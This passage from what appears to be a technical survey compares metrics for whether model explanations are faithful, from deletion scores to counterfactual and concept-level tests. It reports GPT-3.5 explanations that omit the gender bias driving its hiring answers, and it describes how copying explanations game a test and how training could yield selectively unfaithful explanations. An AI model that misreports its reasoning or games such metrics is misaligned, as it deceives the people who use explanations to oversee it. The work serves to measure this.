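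DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for rationales, together with a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its original answer on input $x$. For a rationale $R$, let $x^R$ be the input with only the marked words left in, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the marked words taken out. Then

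$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Rationale sufficiency is the drop in probability when the model sees only the marked words, so lower is better. A value near zero means that the marked words support the answer without the rest of the input. (A later section covers the separate question of whether a model's written reasoning suffices for its answer.) Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the marked words are removed, so higher is better. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a film review, 0.85 when it sees only "funny" and "moving", and 0.40 when it sees the review without those two words. The sufficiency loss is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness is 0.50.

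Both scores need a limit on the rationale's length, because a rationale that marks the entire input has a sufficiency loss of zero, and deleting it leaves the model with no input. When DeYoung and colleagues turn an attribution into a rationale, they keep only as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. They also compute the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average them, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

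Infidelity applies to attributions and takes their actual numbers seriously. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\text{INFD}(\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\delta} \sim \rho}\left[\left(\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \mathbf{a} - \left[s(\mathbf{x}) - s(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\delta})\right]\right)^2\right],$$

where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution $\rho$ that the experimenter chooses. For text, one can code each word as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is deleted. The term $\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \mathbf{a}$ is then the sum of the deleted words' attributions, which should match the fall in probability. If two words with attributions 0.3 and 0.2 disappear and the probability falls by 0.4, the squared error is 0.01. Lower infidelity is better.

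Infidelity has no defined target quantity until the experimenter fixes $\rho$, because the choice of $\rho$ determines which attribution minimizes infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is optimal for vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time. If the experimenter removes one feature at a time completely, the optimal attribution for each feature is the drop in the model's output that its removal causes. A particular weighting over subsets of features makes Shapley values optimal.

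### Where the scores disagree

Suppose an input contains both word A and word B. One model answers yes with probability 1 if the input contains at least one of them, and with probability 0 if it contains neither. A stricter model answers yes only when both words are present.

| Model | Rationale | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if A or B | {A} | 0 | 0 |
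| Yes if A or B | {A, B} | 0 | 1 |
| Yes only if A and B | {A} | 1 | 1 |
| Yes only if A and B | {A, B} | 0 | 1 |

For the "or" model, the rationale {A} gets perfect sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness, because B keeps the answer at yes after A is deleted. For the "and" model, the same rationale gets the worst sufficiency and perfect comprehensiveness. Both metrics are working correctly, since A was enough for the "or" model's answer but was not needed for it. A list of marked words does not specify whether those words were enough for the answer or needed for it.

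Infidelity does not resolve the matter, because the best attribution depends on which words the experimenter deletes. If the experimenter deletes one word at a time from the "or" model's input, the probability does not change, so the best attribution is 0 for both words. If the experimenter always deletes both, any two attributions that add up to 1 have zero infidelity, including 5 and −4. If the experimenter deletes A, B or both with equal chances, the best attribution is one third for each word, and even that leaves an infidelity of about 0.11. All these scores change smoothly with the model's probabilities, so they meet the continuity requirement, but that requirement does not help determine which attribution is faithful.

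In both models {A, B} does well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness alike, which might suggest simply requiring good results on both. But the best rationale on one score is not always the best on the other. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria $F$ and $F'$ rank-non-equivalent if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ such that

$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e,$$

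where $e \succ_F e'$ means that $F$ scores $e$ as more faithful. They prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity are rank-non-equivalent in every pairing, using a single model with four features. Removing one feature at a time lowers the model's score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. The proof compares three attributions and, for the two rationale scores, keeps the top two features of each. Rescaled to probabilities, the results are as follows.

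| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| (0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15) | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different attribution does best on each criterion, even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score. The attribution with zero infidelity does worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because features 1 and 2 are nearly useless without features 3 and 4.

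DeYoung and colleagues' own results contain one such reversal, although an existence proof cannot establish how common these reversals are in practice. Their model decided whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs from the e-SNLI dataset. They ranked the words by attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from its tokens. Attention did slightly better than a random ordering on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

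### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues give a general form for faithfulness metrics, made up of a distribution of comparisons, an assessment rule and an aggregation rule. The three criteria differ in how they fill in this form. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each make one comparison, but sufficiency keeps only the rationale and rewards a high score, while comprehensiveness removes the rationale and rewards a low score. Infidelity draws many comparisons from $\rho$ and penalises the average squared error in the predicted change. Because the form reproduces each criterion's ranking exactly, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria define different quantities.

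They conclude that everyone agrees an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it should represent the model's behaviour accurately, but that this requirement doesn't specify how to interpret a list of words or numbers as a description of that behaviour. The interpretation has to come from the setting. Shanklin and colleagues look for reasons in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

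The example is again the notice that US law requires lenders to send to refused loan applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in log-odds among groups of features by Shapley values, and names the groups with the largest shares. The result depends on the reference profile, and the purpose of the notice helps in choosing one. The notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and is meant to help applicants see where they fell short. The official interpretation of the regulation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. These considerations favour a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses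 a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

The setting gives less guidance on factors that act together. In the earlier loan example, correcting either of two linked factors removes their whole joint effect, which counts against splitting that effect between them. But suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, as in the earlier "or" model, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a ranking by individual corrections would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, and they do not examine whether the notice's purpose justifies the assessment and aggregation rules. Their framework usefully makes a lender or auditor state and defend these choices, but here it narrows the options without settling on a single criterion.

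### Inputs unlike anything in training

All of these criteria use the model's response to the altered input without correcting for how unusual that input is. A review reduced to "funny moving", or to a row of mask symbols (placeholders for hidden words), may change the model's answer merely because it is strange. If broken text lowers the model's confidence regardless of which words are missing, both comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss rise. The higher comprehensiveness makes the rationale look more faithful, while the higher sufficiency loss makes it look less faithful.

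Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, show how bad the problem can get with RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Such models usually see 12% or 15% of words masked during their initial training, but a deletion test may mask up to 100%. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), the models did worse on fully masked inputs than a rule that always guesses the most common class. A model that handled missing text sensibly should at least match that rule.

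An older fix, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the supposedly important words from the training data and trains a new model on what remains. Madsen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, leaks the correct label, and measures a different model from the one people want to understand. The label leaks because an explainer tends to mark different words as important for different classes, so the pattern of deletions can reveal the class. Three more recent fixes avoid retraining for each explanation.

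### Making masked text normal for the model

Before explaining the model, Madsen and colleagues fine-tune it to perform its task and handle masked inputs at the same time. They leave half of each batch of examples intact. For each example in the other half, they draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words. Across 16 classification datasets, this did not reduce the model's performance on unmasked text, although the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train stably on two synthetic tasks.

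Madsen and colleagues then check that the masked inputs are now normal for the model. A statistical test compares the model's internal activations on each masked input with the range of its activations on randomly masked validation data. A low p-value indicates that the input is unusual for the model. The masked inputs passed consistently only after the special fine-tuning. This is more of a check than earlier deletion studies offered, but Madsen and colleagues point out that passing cannot prove an input is normal, because normality is the test's null hypothesis.

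To score an attribution method, they mask the most important words (say, the top tenth), recompute the attributions on what is left, mask the next tenth, and continue until nothing remains. Recomputing matters because a word can become important once its near-duplicate is masked, as B does in the "or" model once A is masked. The score is the area between two curves of model performance, one for this masking order and one for random masking. Random masking therefore scores zero, which meets the requirement that an uninformative explanation have a known score.

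On SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, the gradient scored 12.2%. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by how much the output changes when only that word is masked, reached 51.6%. A beam search that looks directly for the most damaging masking order reached 56.4%. The gradient multiplied by the input, with the sign kept, scored −3.7%, slightly worse than random masking.

Leave-one-out uses the same masking operation as the test, and the beam search optimises the test score itself. Their high scores therefore show that they find words whose masking hurts this model, which is a legitimate sense of importance, but don't independently confirm that they are faithful in any other sense. The scale also has a weakness, because a normalised version of the score is supposed to reach 100% when an explanation immediately does as much damage as masking everything, yet the beam search scores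 187%. Methods that distinguish words for and against an answer can remove only the supporting words, which pushes the model towards the opposite label and makes it do worse than guessing.

The procedure is also limited because developers must adopt it when they train the model. It suits masked language models, which already have a mask symbol. Madsen and colleagues suggest ways to extend it to models that generate text one token at a time, but leave this to future work.

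### F-Fidelity: limiting how much disappears

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, start from a stated target. A good explanation of a given size should minimise the total variation distance

$$\text{TVD}\left(P_{Y \mid X},\; P_{Y \mid X \odot M}\right),$$

where $M$ is a mask that keeps the marked parts of the input and $X \odot M$ is what survives. Having a target puts the method ahead of most deletion scores, but this one is ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues introduce the distribution as that of the data, then describe the distance as concerning the classifier's output. The two readings can come apart. A word may carry information about the correct label while the model ignores it, and only the second reading would then treat the word as unimportant.

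Since nobody can compute the target directly, F-Fidelity estimates something related:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs from which a random share of the elements is missing, up to a fraction $\beta$. The explanations play no part in this step, so they cannot leak the label, and one copy serves for every explanation method.
2. Take the $s$ highest-scoring elements of an explanation and remove a random fraction $\alpha$ of them, but never more than $\beta$ of the whole input.
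3. Record how far the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over the random removals and the test cases.

For an input of 100 tokens and an explanation of 40, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the removal step would take out 20 tokens without the cap. The cap reduces this to 10, which keeps the altered input within the range the copy was trained on. A companion score measures the damage from removing elements outside the explanation under the same cap, which should be small.

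To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of faithfulness they already knew. They made these by replacing growing shares of a good explanation with noise, assuming that more noise means less faithfulness. This is a form of diagnosticity test, which a later section covers. They then used a rank correlation to measure how well each metric recovered the true order by removing important elements, with −1 meaning perfect recovery. For one image explainer on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, plain deletion scored +0.81 and remove-and-retrain +0.99, so both nearly reversed the true order. F-Fidelity scored −0.60. On a second image dataset, it reached −1.00 with both explainers.

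On two text datasets, SST-2 and the yes/no question set BoolQ, plain deletion already recovered the order almost perfectly, and F-Fidelity did no better. Zheng and colleagues infer that text classifiers are robust to missing words, and they recommend the simpler scores when random masking barely lowers a model's accuracy. The inference seems too strong, because an explanation and a version of it with 20% more noise differ a good deal, so a fairly crude score could put them in order. Comparing two real attribution methods that disagree on a handful of words is harder.

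F-Fidelity also has a theorem about how many elements matter. The theorem assumes that the elements fall into tiers of influence, that the chance of a correct answer depends only on how many elements of each tier remain, and that the explainer ranks elements by ideal Shapley values. If the most influential tier has $c_1$ elements and the input has $n$, the score rises as the assumed explanation size $s$ grows to $c_1$, and falls once $s$ exceeds the larger of $c_1$ and $\beta n / \alpha$. The turning point gives the size of the top tier. This guarantee holds under the theorem's assumptions, but language seldom satisfies them. With "not good", for example, the chance of a correct answer depends on whether those two particular words remain together, which a count per tier cannot express.

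### ICE: comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model alone and change the comparison. They ask whether the words an explanation picks out do better than random words under the same alteration of the input. If deletion makes every input strange, it should handicap both sides. Their basic quantity resembles sufficiency, rescaled by what the model does with an empty input:

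$$\text{retention}(R) = \frac{s(x^{R}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}.$$

In their example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 given only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 given no input. The two words therefore retain 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over no input, or 79%. They then draw 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the rationale has higher retention than 46 of these sets, its win rate is 92%. An uninformative explanation should have a win rate of about 50%.

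Basu and Chakraborty mainly alter the input in two ways. Deletion removes every word outside the rationale. Retrieval infill replaces those words with passages from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label, so that the text keeps a natural length and appearance. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using attention and gradient attributions to select the top 20% of words to keep.

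Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English configurations had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used the gradient. In the worst individual cases, the gradient selected "a" instead of "gorgeous" and lost to every random set. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations anti-faithful, but the label is too strong for many of the 18. Nine have win rates between 45% and 50%, and the few confidence intervals they publish mostly extend 3 to 6 points either way. Only two of the 18 fall below 40%. It is safer to conclude that about a third of the configurations gave no evidence of beating random words, and that a few were clearly worse.

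That finding is a reason not to take a raw sufficiency score at face value. DeYoung and colleagues did report results for random orderings in *ERASER*, although Basu and Chakraborty criticise it for having no random baselines. Those results were dataset averages, given for reference, whereas ICE compares the explanation with random sets on each example and attaches intervals to the result.

Changing the type of alteration can reverse the verdict:

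| Model and task (attention) | Win rate under deletion | Win rate under retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB (long film reviews) | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The first row shows the largest gap Basu and Chakraborty found, about 44 points. They recommend reporting both figures and treating them as bounds when they differ, but there is no proof that a true value lies between them. The two figures may also measure different things. Deletion tests whether the marked words support the answer in isolation, whereas infill tests whether they still lead to that answer among unrelated text that may favor another. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, these are different distributions of comparisons, so both win rates for Llama 3.2 could be right.

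ICE's main measure, the win rate, shares a blind spot with sufficiency. For the "or" model, {A} retains the full answer and beats any set of irrelevant words, but the win rate doesn't show that B would have done just as well. Comparison with random words doesn't make the score stable either. When Basu and Chakraborty reworded the e-SNLI prompt for GPT-2, the win rate of gradient attributions rose from 14.7% to 68.6%. The rewording may have changed how GPT-2 used the sentences, in which case a faithful score should change too. But then a win rate measured with one prompt is poor evidence about the same model under another.

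## Comparing the influences a model states with the influences measured

A free-text explanation implies that some features of the question influenced the answer and others did not. An experimenter can change one feature, measure how much the answer changes, and compare the result with what the explanation implies. Deletion scores do not apply directly to such an explanation because it does not mark words to delete or give numbers to add up.

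### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test, which later metrics build on. They insert one or more words into a question. If the model's answer changes, the insertion made the difference, and the explanation of the new answer should mention at least one of the inserted words. With $W$ for the inserted words, $x'$ for the edited question, $f$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation,

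$$f(x') \neq f(x) \;\text{ and }\; W \cap e(x') = \emptyset \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; e(x') \text{ is unfaithful}.$$

In one example, a text describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the model must classify the statement "A tall person in a suit" against it. The model answers "neutral". When the statement becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction" and explains that "a man is not a tall person". This explanation fails the faithfulness test because it leaves out "blue", the word that changed the answer.

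Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to T5-base, a small language model, which they trained on three datasets to answer and explain in four arrangements. To find insertions that change the answer, they trained a second model to fill gaps in a question so that the question fits a given answer, then had it insert words that fit a different answer. They also tried inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. In the worst case, on a set of common-sense questions called CoS-E, at least one insertion changed the answer on 67% of the test questions. On 59% of the test questions, at least one insertion changed the answer and was missing from the explanation.

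These percentages depend on the search as well as on the explanations. Atanasova and colleagues tried four candidates at each of four positions, and they note that trying more could find more unfaithful explanations. In ten of the twelve combinations of arrangement and dataset, explanations omitted answer-changing words more often when the words were random than when the trained editor chose them. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the random words are rare in the datasets. They also warn that the test is incomplete, since it checks only the reasons for changed answers.

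An inserted word may also change how the model weighs other words. If "blue" made the model weigh "tall" differently, an explanation about tallness would be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues hold that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because inserting it changed the answer. That seems reasonable if the purpose is to tell a reader what the answer depends on, but it means the test checks claims about dependence and not claims about intermediate steps.

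Siegel and colleagues (2024) identified two more serious flaws in the test. A model can pass perfectly by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the copy always contains the inserted word. Because the test uses only the model's top answer, it can also count a shift of two percentage points and ignore one of 48, as in the earlier example.

### Replacing the verdict with a correlation

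The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) is meant to fix both flaws by comparing the influence of inserted words that explanations mention with the influence of those they leave out. For each insertion $i$, let $I_i$ be the total variation distance between the model's answer distributions before and after the insertion. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word or another form of it, and 0 otherwise. The CCT score is the Pearson correlation between $I$ and $M$ over many insertions.

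Because $M$ takes only two values, the correlation has a simpler form. Let $p$ be the share of insertions that the explanations mention, $\bar{I}_1$ the average impact of those insertions, $\bar{I}_0$ the average impact of the rest, and $\sigma_I$ the standard deviation of the impacts. The covariance of $I$ and $M$ is $p(1-p)(\bar{I}_1 - \bar{I}_0)$, and the standard deviation of $M$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

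$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\bar{I}_1 - \bar{I}_0}{\sigma_I}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

In the earlier example of four inserted words with impacts of 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, explanations that mentioned only the first two scored 0.99. If the explanations instead mention the words with impacts of 0.7 and 0.1, the average impact is 0.4 for the mentioned words and 0.3 for the others, and the score falls to 0.16, although the explanations are the same length.

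The top of the scale is harder to interpret. Whether an explanation mentions a word is a yes-or-no variable, so it can't correlate perfectly with graded impacts. An explainer scores highest by mentioning exactly the words whose impact exceeds some threshold. If impacts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible CCT would be about 0.87. The maximum depends on how the impacts are distributed, so a score of 0.41 does not mean "41% faithful", and the same score can be closer to the maximum on one dataset than on another.

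Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20 solved examples with human-written explanations, whose style the models imitated. The experimenters inserted random adjectives and adverbs, had a chat version of Llama 2 judge which edited sentences made sense, and kept the best fifth. The results below are for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterwards.

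| Dataset | Share of answer-changing words missing from explanations (lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions with five options) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

On the old test, ECQA had the most faithful explanations of the three datasets for every model size. ECQA's human-written explanations are long because they justify the right option and also refute the wrong ones. Models imitating them repeated so much of the question that they mentioned most of the influential words along with most of the others. A word's appearance in an explanation therefore indicated little about whether it had influenced the answer, which is why the correlation is near zero. By contrast, the ComVE explanations omitted most of the words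 that changed the answer, but the words they did include were somewhat more likely to be influential.

### Gameability

The ECQA result raises the question of how well a model can score on any such metric when its explanations carry no information about what influenced it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric as $\alpha$-gameable on a dataset if some model reaches an expected score of at least $\alpha$, in the limit of unlimited data, while whether its explanations mention an insertion is statistically independent of that insertion's impact. This definition supplies the baseline that a grounded score needs, and it covers every uninformative explainer rather than one chosen example.

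They prove that the original counterfactual test, rescaled so that higher is better, is 1-gameable on every dataset. The proof constructs a model that picks its answers at random and copies the question as its explanation. Random answers sometimes change between the two versions of a question, and whenever they do, the copy includes the inserted word. The model therefore gets a perfect score even though nothing in the question influenced its answers.

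They prove that the limit is 0 for the CCT. If mentions and impacts are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so their covariance and correlation are zero. The correlation measured on a sample approaches the true correlation as the sample grows, so the expected score approaches zero. The proof depends on the unstated assumption that mentions vary. The copying model's mentions don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. Anyone using the CCT therefore needs a rule for that case, and assigning it a score of 0 would fit the theorem.

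These theorems cover only explanations that are independent of the measured impacts. An explanation can also correlate with the impacts without reporting how the model reached its answer. Suppose a second model writes the explanations, without access to the first model's probabilities, by guessing which words most people would consider decisive. If those words usually influence the first model too, the guesses will correlate with the impacts and earn a positive CCT. Siegel and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about their own results. When a task has one natural solution, a competent model trained to give human-sounding explanations may describe that solution correctly without reporting anything about its own processing. Their tasks are mostly of this common-sense kind, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a model's explanations are faithful when its real reason is one people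 would disapprove of.

Training a model to maximize these scores would also be risky. A model rewarded for passing the original test could learn to copy its input. Under the correlational version, it could learn to write bare lists of influential adjectives and adverbs, the only kinds of words the experimenters insert. Siegel and colleagues think the danger is greatest when developers also train for human approval, because the model might then learn to be faithful except where people would dislike its reasons.

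### What the probabilities add

The CCT changed the original test by comparing mentioned with unmentioned words and by measuring impact on a continuous scale instead of recording only whether the answer changed. To find out how much the continuous impact contributed, Siegel and colleagues (2025) tested a version without it, the phi-CCT. It sets the impact to 1 if the top answer changes and to 0 if it doesn't, then correlates this with the same yes-or-no mentions. (The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two variables that each take only two values.) The covariance argument still applies, so the phi-CCT is also at most 0-gameable.

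The experiment covered 75 models from 13 families, and 41 of the models were tuned to follow instructions. The experimenters chose 20,000 insertions for each dataset, using a stricter filter that kept only the 5% another model rated most natural. They varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, whether the prompt included human-written explanations, and, for the instruction-tuned models, the prompt's instructions about length.

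Across all these settings, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT ($R^2 = 0.92$), while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 9%. So nearly all of the difference between the original test and the CCT came from comparing impactful with harmless insertions, rather than from using probabilities.

The likely reason is that intermediate impacts were rare. Most random insertions barely changed the model's probabilities, and many of the others shifted them almost entirely from one answer to another. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B is given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and must judge whether the older man is outdoors. Describing the building as "greyish" raises the probability of "entailment" from 0.2% to 93.8%. The new explanation mentions the sweeping but not the colour. A test that records only whether the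 answer changed loses almost no information in such a case. Models were even more confident in their answers when they explained first, because the written explanation had usually determined the answer already. Overconfidence from instruction tuning does not explain the result, because $R^2$ was 0.94 among the models without such tuning.

Parcalabescu and Frank had earlier counted the CCT's use of probabilities as an advantage, because it avoids having to judge whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing. The new result does not refute this, since the datasets have fixed answer options, which make top answers easy to compare. It does undermine the assumption that a continuous score must be much more informative than a binary one. The phi-CCT violates the continuity requirement on any question where two answers are nearly tied, but such questions hardly affected the totals.

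An $R^2$ across widely differing models and prompts does not guarantee that the two scores will rank two similar models the same way. The experiment also made only the measure of impact continuous. Mentions were all-or-nothing in both scores, so a passing reference to a word counted as much as naming it as the sole reason. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions more finely, but early results suggested that this would introduce new errors.

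### Rare influences and long explanations

The phi-CCT's simplicity makes another problem visible. It is a comparison of two rates: the true-mention rate $T$, which is the share of answer-changing insertions that explanations mention, and the false-mention rate $F$, which is the share of harmless insertions that they mention. The original test measures only $T$. Let $k$ be the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of harmless ones. Writing the phi coefficient in terms of the four possible outcomes (an insertion matters or not, and the explanation mentions it or not) and substituting the two rates gives

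$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T - F)}{\sqrt{(kT + F)\,\big(k(1-T) + (1-F)\big)}}.$$

Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of the words that don't. If the two sorts of word are equally common, then $k = 1$, both brackets under the root equal 1, and the score is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.60$. If there is one answer-changing word for every ten harmless ones, then $k = 0.1$ and

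$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{0.316 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.28 \times 0.82}} \approx 0.40.$$

Out of 1,100 insertions, the explanations now mention 80 that mattered and 200 that didn't. A mention has therefore become a poor sign of influence, even though the explanations are no less accurate about either sort of word.

This dependence can reverse a comparison. For example, the same model, told to be brief, might mention only 50% of the answer-changing words and only 5% of the harmless ones.

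| Answer-changing insertions | phi-CCT, fuller explanations (80% and 20%) | phi-CCT, brief explanations (50% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all insertions | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One for every ten harmless | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1.4% of all insertions | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The last row isn't extreme, since only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. Siegel and colleagues found that both the CCT and the phi-CCT rated this model as more faithful when it was told to be concise than when it was told to be comprehensive. This is because, when so few words change the answer, the correlation penalises superfluous mentions much more than omissions.

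Some penalty of this kind is appropriate for a reader who wants to know whether a mentioned word mattered. But $k$ depends mainly on which words the experimenter inserts, so an experimenter who chose more provocative adjectives would get a different score even if the model explained its answers in the same way. The model also affects $k$. If one of two models is harder to sway with irrelevant words, it will have a smaller $k$ and a lower score, even if both models have identical mention rates.

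### F-AUROC

Siegel and colleagues treat the explanation as a classifier that separates words that change the answer from words that don't. They ask an instruction-tuned model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that gives no instruction about length. Each level gives a point with the false-mention rate on the horizontal axis and the true-mention rate on the vertical. They add the corners $(0,0)$, for explanations that mention nothing, $(1,1)$, for explanations that mention everything, and $(1,0)$. The F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. It is named after the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a standard metric for classifiers.

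With only the fuller explanations from the example, at $(0.2, 0.8)$, the area is

$$\frac{1 + T - F}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.8 - 0.2}{2} = 0.80.$$

Adding the brief explanations at $(0.05, 0.5)$ raises the score to 0.83. The score does not depend on the ratio $k$, because each rate is an average over one type of word. Reducing the proportion of answer-changing words from a half to a hundredth therefore does not change the expected score, but it leaves fewer cases from which to estimate $T$. At a proportion of 1.4%, 20,000 insertions include only about 280 such cases.

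F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable. If mentions are independent of impact, then $T$ and $F$ both approach the overall mention rate as the data grow, so every point approaches the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the area approaches 0.5. Since these two corners are always included, 0.5 is also the lowest possible score. A model that mentions harmless words more often than influential ones would therefore have a negative phi-CCT but an F-AUROC of 0.5, the same as an uninformative model. In a finite sample, an uninformative model can also score above 0.5 by chance, but never below it.

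F-AUROC does not depend on $k$, but it may still depend on the choice of words, because a different vocabulary could change $T$ and $F$. Atanasova and colleagues found that explanations usually omit random words more often than words from a trained editor. The score also describes what a model can do across five prompts, whereas a user normally reads one explanation at one length, so it suits comparing models better than judging a single explanation. It requires no probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues could apply it to proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All their metrics rose with model size and task accuracy, a trend discussed in a later section.

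Some errors affect every version of the insertion test. Detecting mentions by matching words misses synonyms and counts "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention of the colour. The test also misses redundant reasons, as deletion does. If a question already contains one sufficient reason for the answer, inserting another will hardly change the probabilities, even if the model uses it. The test will then count a correct citation of the new reason as a false mention.

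### From words to concepts

People usually want to know whether a concept influenced a model's answer, such as whether its assessment of a job applicant depended on the applicant's gender. Because a question may express gender through names, pronouns and nouns together, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change whole concepts rather than single words such as adverbs. They also object that the counterfactual test grades the explanation of the edited question, which may be more or less faithful than the explanation of the original question.

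Matton and colleagues open with an example of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with suitable traits. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age most of the time and never mentioned gender.

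To define the metric, let $x$ be a question and $C$ one of its concepts, such as the candidates' genders. Let $V$ be the set of values the concept could take and $V'$ the same set without its current value. The question $x_{c \to c'}$ is identical to $x$ except that the concept has changed from $c$ to $c'$. The causal effect of the concept is the average KL divergence between the model's answers to the edited and original questions:

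$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c' \in V'} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\right).$$

The explanation-implied effect is the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its edited versions:

$$\text{EE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c' \in V} P\left(\text{explanation implies } C \text{ mattered} \mid x_{c \to c'}\right).$$

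The faithfulness of the model's explanations on question $x$ is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE over the concepts in that question. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Matton and colleagues avoid pooling the concepts from all questions into one correlation, because some questions may have larger effects and more mentions overall. Pooling could then produce a high correlation even if the explanations put the concepts in the wrong order on every question.

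This definition gives the metric a well-defined causal quantity to measure. The effect is specific to one question rather than averaged over many, and it is direct because the edit holds all the other concepts fixed. The definition assumes that such an edit is possible.

### Estimating the effects

The estimation relies on GPT-4o as an assistant:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question, their current values and plausible alternatives, and sorts the concepts into categories such as identity or behaviour.
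2. It rewrites the question to change one concept, either by replacing its value (for instance, swapping the two people's genders) or by removing the information.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts each one presents as influences. In practice, Matton and colleagues used only the explanations of the original questions for this, to save cost and because an explanation can't be expected to mention a concept that the edit removed.

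Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of a probability distribution, so Matton and colleagues let related questions inform one another. For each edit, they model how the log-odds of answer $y$ against a reference answer $y_0$ change:

$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y_0)} = \alpha_y + \beta_y I, \qquad \beta_y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_K^2),$$

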